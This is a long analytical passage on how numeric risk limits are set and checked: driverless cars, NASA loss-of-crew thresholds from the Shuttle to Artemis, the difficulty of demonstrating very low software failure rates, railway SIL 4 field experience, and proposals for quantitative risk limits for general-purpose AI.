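Koopman's other objection is that a fleet's good average safety record does not excuse negligence. A court would not excuse a driver who ran a red light and killed someone just because he had driven carefully for twenty years, and Koopman sees no reason to treat a company differently. On this view, some behaviour is unacceptable at any frequency, much as aviation regulators ban designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The rule is harder to apply to a learned system, because its developers may not be able to explain why it ran the light or guarantee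 that it won't do so again.

The usual reply is that people also die in every year spent waiting for a better system. If automated cars did a tenth of American driving with a death rate 20 percent below the average, they would save about 730 people a year, so a five-year delay would mean about 3,700 more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves, also at RAND, found that allowing cars that were 10 percent safer than the average driver saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios than waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. The British government similarly argues in *Automated vehicles* against going beyond "careful and competent", because a stricter standard would probably delay the cars and their expected benefits.

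The reply is strong on total deaths, provided the cars replace average driving and not bus journeys or the trips of unusually careful drivers. It doesn't address the objection about who bears the risk, although a regulator could allow early deployment and still forbid a rise in pedestrian deaths. The harder problem is establishing that the cars are modestly safer. By the RAND method, it takes about 11 billion miles, forty times Waymo's total, to show that a fleet's death rate is 20 percent below the human rate. A regulator who wants to approve slightly safer cars early would have to rely instead on injury data, simulations and the manufacturer's safety case.

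## Human spaceflight: the probability of losing the crew

NASA had to rely mostly on calculated risks for the Space Shuttle. A company with driverless cars can compare its crashes with those of human drivers over billions of miles, but NASA had no such record when the Shuttle first flew in 1981, and the Shuttle made only 135 flights before NASA retired it thirty years later. For new spacecraft, NASA later set limits on the probability per mission of "loss of crew", meaning the death or permanent disability of at least one person on board. These limits are far looser than those for airliners, partly because the people at risk are a few trained volunteers.

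### What the Shuttle's risk turned out to be

In January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for more than 270 years before expecting to lose one.

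Even the engineers seem to have been too optimistic about the first flights. In 2017 Bill Gerstenmaier, then NASA's associate administrator for human exploration, put the risk on early flights at about 1 in 12, according to SpaceNews. Models from the time of those flights had put it between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000, which is roughly 40 to 400 times lower. If all 24 flights before the Challenger accident had carried a risk of 1 in 12, the chance of losing no crew would have been about 12 percent.

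By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA's estimate was about 1 in 90. The programme had lost a second crew in 2003, when Columbia broke up on re-entry, so its overall record was two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5. With only two losses, that record is compatible with an average risk of between about 1 in 19 and 1 in 560. This range excludes the managers' figure but includes both 1 in 90 and 1 in 200, so the record could not be used to choose between them.

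### A threshold and a goal

NASA's older rules for crewed spacecraft relied mainly on redundancy. NASA revised them in 2008 to let each programme decide how much redundancy it needed by analysing the risks. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which oversees safety at the agency, approved of the change. But in a 2009 recommendation, quoted in *Current Issues of the Safety Goal and Safety Threshold Policy* (Groen, 2011), the panel said the new approach would work only if everyone shared an understanding of "sufficiently safe". It therefore recommended that NASA itself state the acceptable risk levels and help its engineers judge "how safe is safe enough".

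The panel had raised a related problem in 2006. Before a recent Shuttle launch, managers had concentrated on two of 569 known hazards that could destroy the vehicle, without estimating the overall chance that any of the 569 would do so. If each had a probability of 1 in 50,000 per flight, the overall chance would be about 1 in 88.

NASA responded with a policy that sets two numbers for each type of mission. The threshold is the highest risk NASA will tolerate when deciding whether to acquire a spacecraft. The goal is a lower risk that the spacecraft should reach over time. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, explain that a new design usually carries more risk than NASA would accept in the long term, and that engineers can reduce that risk as flights reveal faults. Until a spacecraft meets the goal, its programme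 must keep improving its safety, although the policy doesn't specify a rate. Even a spacecraft that meets the goal must be as safe as reasonably practicable.

This looks much like HSE's scheme of intolerable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risks, except that NASA expects the tolerable level to fall as a spacecraft matures. The policy did not set the numbers. The panel had suggested starting from the thresholds of Constellation, the programme then supposed to replace the Shuttle.

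### From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 270

Bergin's *NASA evaluating CCP Loss Of Crew and Mishap procedures* quotes the panel's minutes, which explain where Constellation's number came from. The programme began with a goal of 1 in 1,000, about ten times better than the Shuttle. This goal matched what the Astronaut Office had asked for, and a 2005 study had suggested that it was possible. After looking closely at the danger from small meteoroids and orbital debris, the designers concluded that 1 in 1,000 was "an impossible number to meet" and changed it to 1 in 270. The panel was sceptical even of that, but NASA said it was the best it could come up with.

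NASA later cancelled Constellation but kept its number for the commercial crew programme, in which Boeing and SpaceX developed capsules to take astronauts to the International Space Station. According to the minutes, this was "to keep an even playing field", meaning that the commercial capsules should be as safe as Constellation's would have been.

In its first certification requirements for these capsules, NASA (2010) explains the figures less fully. It traces them to an earlier requirements document, calls them consistent with the agency's goals and thresholds, and says that a capsule meeting them would be about ten times safer than the Shuttle during ascent and entry. This comparison is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The limits for the two phases add up to 1 in 500, so the comparison implies a Shuttle risk of about 1 in 50 for ascent and entry alone. That is worse than the 1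 in 90 that NASA estimated for an entire Shuttle flight at the end of the programme. Compared with the Shuttle's actual record, in which both lost crews died during ascent or entry, the capsule would be about seven times safer.

### How the phase limits fit together

Ed Mango, the head of the commercial crew programme, said in a 2011 interview with *Air & Space* magazine, reproduced by Boing Boing, that the limit was 1 in 500 for ascent, "independently" 1 in 500 for entry, and 1 in 270 for the whole mission. But two risks of 1 in 500 add up to 1 in 250, so a capsule at both limits would exceed the mission limit even with no risk in orbit.

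The requirements documents are consistent. The 2010 version allows 1 in 1,000 for each phase. NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2015) allows 1 in 500 for the two combined, and NASA's 2017 revision kept that figure. Mango or the magazine probably mistook the combined limit for a limit on each phase. The last column below shows the total risk minus the ascent and entry risk.

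| Version | Ascent and entry | Whole mission | Left for the time in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mango's description | 1 in 500 each, or 1 in 250 together | 1 in 270 | Nothing |
| 2010 requirements | 1 in 1,000 each, or 1 in 500 together | 1 in 270 | 1 in 587 |
| 2015 requirements for contractors | 1 in 500 together | 1 in 200 | 1 in 333 |

Mango gave a good reason for separate limits, which was to stop a company from using a very safe ascent to excuse weak protection during entry. The 2015 document dropped the separate limits. Contractors still calculate the two risks separately, but NASA checks only the sum, so a capsule with a risk of 1 in 3,000 on ascent and 1 in 600 on entry would pass.

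### Why debris dominates

A capsule may stay docked at the station for 210 days, with its heat shield exposed to meteoroids and debris. If something damages the shield and nobody notices before the capsule leaves orbit, the crew could die on re-entry. Mango said this risk pushed the mission figure down to 1 in 270. On Shuttle flights, which lasted a week or two, launch and re-entry ranked as bigger dangers.

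The limit therefore depends heavily on the length of the stay. Under the 2010 requirements, time in orbit could account for 46 percent of the permitted risk. If the risk in orbit grows in proportion to time, the same capsule would have a total risk of about 1 in 473 on a 14-day mission.

It also depends on the debris model. Donald McErlean, a member of the safety panel, told a 2017 meeting that the models had been validated "to some degree" but were not perfect (Foust, 2017, *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold*). NASA's analysis of a Shuttle flight to the Hubble telescope put the risk from debris alone at 1 in 185, with an error factor of 1.35. If the same factor applied to the orbital part of a capsule's risk, a calculated total risk of 1 in 270 could be anywhere from 1 in 233 to 1 in 307.

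When further studies showed that the capsules would not meet the 1 in 270 requirement, again mainly because of debris, NASA split it. Contractors had to achieve 1 in 200 by design, and NASA committed to closing the gap through its own operations, for example by inspecting docked capsules, choosing the docking port or shortening the stay. If the combined risk of ascent and entry stays at 1 in 500, those measures have to remove 43 percent of the risk in orbit. The panel accepted the arrangement but noted that some of the measures, such as inspection by spacewalk, carry their own risks.

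Finding a damaged heat shield helps only if the crew has another way home. NASA had not finished its rescue plans in 2015, so it told contractors to assume that a rescue mission would succeed 97 to 99 percent of the time, before allowing for the rescue capsule's own re-entry risk. A fault found in orbit that rules out re-entry is therefore counted as having only a few percent chance of killing the crew. The document cites no data for the assumed success rate.

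### How NASA judged compliance

A contractor meets the requirement if the mean of its calculated risk is no higher than the limit. Flights would take too long to confirm the result. NASA asked for at least two crewed launches a year, and at that rate a capsule with a risk of exactly 1 in 270 would lose a crew about once every 135 years.

In 2017 McErlean called the estimates the panel's "number one safety-related concern" and expected that NASA would have to waive the requirement. By November, a NASA official thought that both companies would meet it or come close, according to SpaceNews. In September 2018 Boeing and SpaceX both said that their analyses now showed that they met the requirement. Foust (2018), in *Commercial Crew Providers Believe They Now Meet NASA Safety Requirements*, notes that NASA's programme manager, Kathy Lueders, did not confirm this, because the agency was still assessing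 the companies' models. When SpaceX's capsule first carried astronauts, in May 2020, NASA estimated the probability of losing the crew at 1 in 276. That is about 2 percent below the limit, a margin far smaller than the uncertainty about debris.

McErlean said that both companies had spent considerable time and effort on the target and that their capsules were considerably safer as a result. Boeing, for instance, added protection against debris. He also saw no area in which spending slightly more would have made either capsule much safer, which is close to the test of reasonable practicability.

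Gerstenmaier was warier, saying that "blindly" pursuing a loss-of-crew figure could make a design less safe, because an extra backup system lowers the calculated risk but adds complexity and new ways to fail. He thought the figure was useful for comparing designs within one model but a poor measure of absolute risk, although he had no better one to offer.

Besides limiting the probability of losing the crew, NASA requires the capsule to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophe, with exceptions for parts such as the main structure. Contractors may count the launch escape system when they calculate that probability, but not when they show that the capsule tolerates failures. Otherwise a company could rely on the escape system instead of building a reliable rocket.

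### The Artemis missions

NASA accepts much more risk for Artemis, its programme to return astronauts to the Moon. For the first two landings, the threshold for losing the crew is 1 in 40 during operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole trip, according to a March 2026 report by the agency's inspector general, described in Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*. The same article puts the risk for Apollo crews at 1 in 10. All nine Apollo crews that flew to the Moon returned, which would happen about 39 percent of the time if the risk were 1 in 10 per flight.

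Subtracting 1 in 40 from 1 in 30 leaves 1 in 120 for the launch, the journey and the return. Before the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, NASA estimated a 1 in 125 chance of losing the Orion capsule, which would account for nearly all of that 1 in 120.

The inspector general found gaps in how NASA tests the landers, which SpaceX and Blue Origin are building, and in its analyses of crew survival. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* reports that the uncrewed test landings will not fully reproduce the crewed missions. Currently, the only way into the cabin of SpaceX's lander, about 115 feet above the ground, is by elevator. The inspection and rescue that help the station capsules are not available for the landers, so NASA would have no means of rescuing a crew stranded in space or on the surface. NASA has since added a test flight in Earth orbit before the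 first landing, which it now plans for 2028.

A lunar crew may thus face nine times the risk of a station crew, although both come from the same astronaut corps. One defence is that a Moon landing is worth more and, as Starr argued, people accept greater risks for greater benefits. But none of these figures comes with an estimate of the benefit. Astronauts' consent explains why their risk limits may be higher than those for airline passengers, but doesn't determine how much higher.

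Ordinary occupational limits would allow some crewed missions and rule out others. HSE's upper limit for workers is a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000. An astronaut who flies two station missions in a twenty-year career, each with a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew, has an average yearly risk of about 1 in 2,700, which is within the limit. A single lunar landing with a 1 in 30 chance of losing the crew averages 1 in 600 a year over the same career, which exceeds the limit.

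The history of the station requirement suggests that NASA mostly set its limits by what designers could achieve. The Astronaut Office's request for 1 in 1,000 came closest to stating how much risk the astronauts themselves would accept, and NASA dropped it when the engineers couldn't meet it. When the companies then had trouble meeting 1 in 270 with their capsules, NASA relaxed the contractors' share. The companies did change their designs to meet the limits, but nobody derived those limits from a judgement of how much risk an astronaut should bear.

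### Causes outside the models

These calculations cover only accidents that analysts have thought of. Challenger was lost because hot gas leaking from a booster joint struck the fuel tank, and Columbia because foam from the tank punctured the wing. In both cases, one part of the vehicle damaged another in a way the risk models had missed or underrated. Dezfuli and colleagues report that, in a later NASA study, such causes initially added at least three times as much risk to the Shuttle as the known ones.

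The total risk was therefore at least four times the modelled risk. If the ratio were four for a new capsule with a modelled risk of 1 in 270, its total risk would be 4 in 270, or 1 in 67.5, the same as the Shuttle's actual loss rate.

Dezfuli and colleagues propose subtracting a margin for unmodelled causes from the threshold and requiring designers to meet what remains. At the Shuttle's early ratio of real to modelled risk, about 4 to 1, a real risk of 1 in 270 would require a modelled risk of about 1 in 1,080. Constellation's designers had already found 1 in 1,000 impossible to achieve, so NASA would have had to admit that the real risk was higher or stop flying. The ratio is probably too pessimistic for the newer capsules, which flew without a crew first and have escape systems that can save people from rocket failures nobody predicted. The margin is also supposed to shrink as flights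 accumulate.

NASA's policy doesn't say how to allow for these causes. Dezfuli and colleagues take the thresholds to refer to the actual risk, yet the agency checks them against calculations that leave part of it out. Groen adds that past programmes estimated the risk for a "mature system", one whose early faults engineers had already found and corrected. The first crews would therefore face a higher risk than the official estimate. He thinks most of the risk in a new design comes from not having validated it, rather than from parts failing at random.

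A recent example is Orion's heat shield, which came back from Artemis I with unexpected cracks and divots. NASA spent more than a year finding out why. Wattles reports in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch* that the agency declined to publish a loss-of-crew figure before Artemis II, Orion's first crewed flight. The rocket had flown only once. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said of such numbers, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean in reality". The four astronauts listened by video as engineers discussed the heat shield at the final readiness review.

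## Whether such targets can be shown to be met

NASA could not have flown enough capsules to confirm a 1 in 270 risk of losing a crew, and the hourly limits in aviation and railway signalling are even harder to confirm by testing. The British derived the limit of one in a billion per flight hour with simple arithmetic, but testing it would take more operating time than any manufacturer can accumulate before its equipment enters service.

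### Three divided by the test time

Suppose a unit fails at a constant rate *f* per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*fT*), which is about 5 percent when *fT* equals 3. A tester who sees no failures in *T* hours can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that:

**failure rate ≤ 3 / failure-free hours**

RAND's 275 million miles for automated cars comes from the same rule. The table applies it to the four aviation limits.

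| Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Testing many units at once shortens the test, but a thousand units would still need 340 years to accumulate the hours in the last row. The fleet that Lloyd and Tye imagined, 100 aircraft flying for 33 years, would accumulate only 10 million hours. A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion, and if the engineers then change the design, they have to restart the test.

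For equipment that acts on demand, the tester counts demands, which can often be simulated quickly. Demonstrating the 1 in 10,000 failure probability that HSE would credit to reactor software takes 30,000 failure-free demands. Bishop (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?* that the British nuclear industry uses statistical testing for safety-critical systems.

The rule assumes that the failure rate is constant and that the test resembles real use. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The rule would put its failure rate below 1 in 11,000 hours, but the program would fail the next day. Daniels and Tudor conclude that this kind of statistical model is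 flawed for most software. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their examples break the conditions the model requires. The objection is fair, but a tester who doesn't know about the leap-year fault has no reason to think that the conditions are broken.

### Testing and debugging software

Software faults are systematic, but a program still has a failure rate in use because its inputs arrive unpredictably and a few of them trigger a fault. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether anyone could establish a very low failure rate without an impractically long test.

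Some hoped to fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to less than 1 in 1,000 after the sixth. A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a chance of about 3 in 10¹⁵ per input to fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. If the trend continued, testers would reach that level after removing 23 faults, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time needed to find the last such fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

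Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Faults that cause frequent failures get fixed first, and the rest may take a very long time to appear. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

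Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that can be tested with inputs much faster than they receive them in use. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can try ten a second, the expected wait for a failure drops from over a million years to 1.3 years. This helps with an emergency shutdown system much more than with flight controls. Computers have since made simulated testing much cheaper, but Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the software that checks the system's answers is correct.

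### What prior evidence adds

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini accounted for this with Bayesian statistics, which combine an observer's initial belief about the failure rate with the test results. If the observer starts with almost no belief about the rate, a program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. Showing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would therefore take a billion failure-free hours of testing.

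Suppose instead that the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours, and the test can last only a thousand. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer must put that chance at 46 percent before the test, which then raises it by four percentage points. Nearly all the final confidence comes from the observer's initial belief, so that belief needs a separate justification.

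A development method's good record might give some reason to believe that its next product will meet its target. If all *n* earlier products met their targets, an observer who initially knew nothing about the method's success rate should put the chance that the next one will too at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that is 11 in 12, so the chance that the eleventh product misses its target is still about 8 percent. Few methods have produced even ten products with confirmed failure rates of one in a billion.

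None of this proves that software can't be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini argued that a developer who achieved such a rate would not know it until the product had been used for a very long time. In their 2011 article, they objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ per demand, because what anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter, from a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand for the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor to 10⁻⁹ for that of a newer reactor design proposed for Britain.

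### Why the probabilities of several versions do not multiply

Engineers can claim a very low failure probability for two valves in series if the valves fail independently, and they have tried the same approach with software. Several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the computer takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Suppose three programs each fail on one run in a million and run once a second. If they fail independently, two will be wrong together about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli put the chance of failure in an hour without independence at anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

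Testing can't easily settle whether the versions fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that a given pair fails together once in ten billion hours. Even if the true figure were once in ten million hours, a hundred-year test would probably show no joint failure. The tester would have to measure joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

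There is also good reason to expect joint failures because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, some inputs are hard for every programmer. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard and each version fails on a tenth of them, but never on the others. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Even if the programmers never spoke to each other, two versions will fail together on 1 input in 10,000, which is a hundred times the 1 in a million found by multiplying their separate failure rates.

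In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, by running 27 versions on a million inputs. The average version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis of the same data, which Daniels and Tudor describe, found that a vote among three versions reduced failures by a factor of five to nine. If failures had been independent, the factor would have been nearly 500. Extra versions can therefore be worth having, but their benefit is too uncertain to support a claim that the probability of failure is one in a billion.

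### Hardware by calculation, software by process

Most industries handle this problem by treating the two kinds of failure separately. For random hardware failures, engineers combine component failure rates, as in the FAA's worked case. These rates may even be too high. *Evaluation of Field Data versus Reliability Prediction* (Uhrig and Wend, 2003) found that Siemens' electronic interlockings ran about four times as long between failures as predicted, although that figure covers all failures, not just dangerous ones.

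For software, the standards instead prescribe a development process that is stricter when a failure would be more severe. Aviation's DO-178C has five levels, from A for software that could cause a catastrophe to E for software with no effect on safety. At level C, tests must exercise every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The standard states that a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". The numeric safety calculation therefore includes a failure rate for the hardware but not for the software, which amounts to assuming that the software never fails.

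The standards behind safety integrity levels are less clear, because they put a process and a failure rate in the same table. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, points out that the European railway standard prescribes the same software measures for SIL 3 and SIL 4, although the permitted failure rates differ tenfold. Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still didn't agree on what they could claim for a system built to a given SIL. They suggest that careful development is better evidence that a program has no faults than that it fails at a particular rate. A thorough review makes a remaining fault less likely, but it doesn't show how often that fault would cause a failure.

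### The case for accepting the gap

The best argument for the aviation approach is its record. *Design for Validation* reports that Brian Perry, who was responsible for avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitted that his agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320. The aircraft entered service anyway. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a mailing-list discussion, estimates that its critical computers have since failed at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Daniels and Tudor report that nobody has attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software developed under this regime failing to meet its requirements. They consider nearly thirty years of this experience sufficient.

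The qualification about requirements excludes many failures, because software can contribute to an accident while doing what its requirements specify. At Warsaw in 1993, an A320 overran the runway partly because its software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main wheels carried weight, as specified. MCAS on the 737 MAX also met its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini argue that if the one-in-a-billion target comes from an analysis of accident risk, it must cover failures of every kind, including those that the designers built in.

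As with the one-in-a-billion limit, we can't tell from the record how much the process contributed and how much was due to experienced teams, cautious changes between designs and backup systems. The argument is therefore fairly strong for another airliner from the same manufacturers but much weaker for a new kind of system. Daniels and Tudor report that the European agency already will not accept the process as the only protection against an error that disables all flight controls at once.

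A regulator can also drop the numeric target. The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment from its probability limits because too many factors determine how an evacuation unfolds. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

### SIL 4 equipment in service

Railways now have enough computerised signalling to compare the SIL 4 failure rate with experience. Short, a retired signalling engineer, tried this in 2019. He estimated operating hours from published figures, mostly in manufacturers' brochures, and assumed that the number of installations had grown steadily.

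| Equipment | Units | Estimated operating hours |
|---|---|---|
| European train control, on-board | 12,950 vehicles | 300 million |
| SSI interlockings | 750 | 150 million |
| Westrace interlockings | 1,200 | 150 million |
| LockTrac L90 interlockings | about 400 | 60 million |
| Elektra interlockings | 310 | 50 million |
| Total | | 710 million |

Short knew of no accident caused by a dangerous failure of SIL 4 signalling. To avoid claiming a rate of zero, he assumed one accident, which gives a rate of 1.4 per billion hours. A record with no known accidents gives only about 63 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than this. The upper limit at 95 percent confidence is 4.2 per billion hours.

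SIL 4 limits dangerous failures, though, and most of those don't cause accidents. Short had no count of dangerous failures, so he estimated their number using data on trains that pass red signals. In Britain, about one in 500 of the potentially dangerous signal passings had led to an accident. Assuming 100 to 1,000 dangerous failures for each accident, he estimated a rate of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour. This rate is in the SIL 2 band and is at least ten times higher than SIL 4 permits.

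The result doesn't show that the equipment misses the target, because it is based on an accident that never happened. Short had heard first-hand accounts of two or three dangerous failures, one of them during testing before the equipment entered service. If only two occurred in service, both in equipment in his sample, the rate would be about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, well inside the SIL 4 band. He also left out many types of equipment for lack of data. When he included guesses for some of these, his estimate fell to about 10⁻⁸ per hour, the edge of the band.

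He could not break the failures down by cause either. The European railway agency's figures show just under 500 dangerous signalling failures a year from 2011 to 2015, but they don't list causes and presumably cover old and new equipment together. Nobody seems to have published a fuller count since.

### Speed restrictions lost in a restart

*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a summary by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes a SIL 4 failure in Wales. On 20 October 2017, four trains ran on the line without receiving its temporary speed restrictions. Nobody was hurt, but one train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h.

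The evening before, the computer that sends speed limits to the trains had restarted, erasing the temporary restrictions from its memory. A second computer should have reloaded them. It was built only to SIL 2, so the designers relied on a signaller to check the restrictions on a screen before trains could run again. RAIB's *Report 17/2019 Cambrian Coast line* (2019) found that the reloading and the screen both depended on the same part of the second computer's software. When that part failed, probably because of a corrupted database, the restrictions were not reloaded but the screen still showed them as active, so the signaller's check could not have caught the error.

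The specifications never stated that the two functions needed separate data paths. Neither the hazard analysis nor the testing revealed the problem, and a calculation of random hardware failures would not have either. One failure like the Cambrian one in 710 million hours is compatible with SIL 4. But the Cambrian system had been in service for less than seven years, or at most about 60,000 hours, and the fault could have recurred after any restart. An average over thousands of other installations is weak evidence of the risk on that line.

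The investigators could not use the event log from the second computer because staff restored the service without saving it. Stewart (2024), of the rail regulator, describes the investigators' recommendation that Network Rail, which runs the infrastructure, improve how it records and shares evidence from software failures. Short had to infer his failure count from accidents because the industry publishes almost no such records.

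## Numeric risk limits proposed for general-purpose AI

Most people who have written about risk limits for general-purpose AI describe how a limit should work without saying what it should be. An exception is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has suggested a maximum yearly chance that AI causes human extinction. AI companies and governments mostly limit things that are easier to measure, such as what a model can do.

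### From a risk limit to a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues compare limits on training computation, model capabilities, and risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. Training computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to harm. Capabilities are a better guide, and testers can measure them with some effort. Society cares about the risk itself, but nobody can estimate it reliably yet. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a risk threshold first, then using it to help set a capability threshold, which would guide most decisions.

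Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator lets a company add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands of people. Analysts estimate that a model able to guide a beginner through the whole process would add 1 in 200. Safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten would cut this to 1 in 2,000, so the company may release such a model only with those safeguards in place. Its testers can then check each new model for that ability without estimating the chance of an attack again.

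Koessler and colleagues give only one figure for AI, and they use it as an illustration without choosing a level of risk themselves. In their example, a company that releases a system might be accepting a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with the system's help.

A regulator applying such a number would first have to decide what it covers. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The regulator would also have to choose a period, because a one-year limit could miss a weapon that takes several years to develop. The limit should apply to the absolute increase in risk, since 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is many more deaths than 5 percent more from shark attacks.

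The baseline for measuring added risk is harder to choose. If a company measures what its new model adds to a world that already contains its competitors' models, each release may add very little. Ten successive releases could each add 0.01 percentage points of risk, for a total of 0.1 points, without any company exceeding the limit. Koessler and colleagues also worry about including models that competitors are expected to release in the baseline, because each company could then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

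### Russell's limit on extinction

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell reasons that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Shortform's (2025) summary of a podcast interview gives the looser end of that range, "less than 1 in 100 million annually".

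Russell's starting figure is a thousand times stricter than the American limit on core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. He may have been thinking of the calculated risk of some newer reactor designs. If he had started from the American limit and tightened it by the same factor of 10 to 100, his limit would have been between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. That factor also looks like a judgement, since extinction is far more than a hundred times worse than a meltdown.

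Russell concludes that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". This implies a current risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year, equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction spread evenly over a century. The same article quotes AI executives' estimates of the chance that AI causes catastrophic harm: 25 percent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20 percent from Elon Musk and 10 percent from Sundar Pichai of Google. These are personal guesses, and catastrophic harm could mean something less than extinction.

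If the guesses are even roughly right, though, the weakness of Russell's derivation hardly matters, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year would still be a hundred times too high under a limit of 1 in 100,000. The exact limit would matter only if there were good evidence that the risk was very low.

### The dispute over the analogy

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have reviewed and copied the limits of other industries or countries. These limits vary widely, so a regulator who copies one still has to choose which one. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly frequency ranges from one in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

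In 1993, the NRC abandoned its proposed limit of one in a million per reactor-year on the risk of a large radioactive release, and its limit for large early releases is ten times looser. Behrens and Özcan mistakenly write that American reactor operators have to meet the one-in-a-million figure. This does little harm to their argument, because they want to apply the regulatory arrangement to AI, with a government defining acceptable risk and developers having to show that they meet it.

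At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute brought together AI companies, researchers and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's account of the discussion has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Some participants said that advanced AI is new and keeps changing, so there are few past incidents to learn from, and that it has so many uses that its risks are hard to estimate. Others replied that nuclear power was still new when people began to discuss limits for it.

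The reply is historically sound, since Farmer proposed his criterion eight years before anyone could calculate the risk of a whole plant. But the reply answers the objection about novelty better than the one about general purpose. A reactor has one purpose, and engineers could list its pumps and valves and look up how often they fail. To deal with generality, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a regulator could apply the limit only to single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other company, such as one that built a product on the model, could be held responsible. The limit would then cover fewer events, but someone would still have to estimate the probability of each one.

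Experts seem ambivalent about the analogy with other safety-critical industries. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The idea of basing AI risk thresholds on those industries' thresholds scored 0.61, and the statement that such thresholds may not be applicable to AI scored 0.82.

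### Arguments for and against a number

A limit chosen in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. NASA's experience suggests that this protection is partial. When its contractors' capsules were not going to meet the limit on the probability of losing a crew, NASA relaxed the limit, but outsiders could see the change.

Numbers also let companies compare different dangers. Without them, a company might stop work on a cyberattack capability that adds little risk and continue work on a biological one that adds much more. Koessler and colleagues concede that companies could make this comparison using risk estimates without a limit. They also argue that a risk limit stays useful longer than a list of required safeguards, because it leaves companies free to find better safeguards.

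The main argument against a limit is that it is only as good as the estimates companies compare with it. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, as the fuel depots' calculations suggest. Koessler and colleagues propose that a regulator check the estimates or require companies to divide a risk into steps and have a different assessor estimate each one. For a biological attack, the steps could be having the idea, acquiring the agent, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it.

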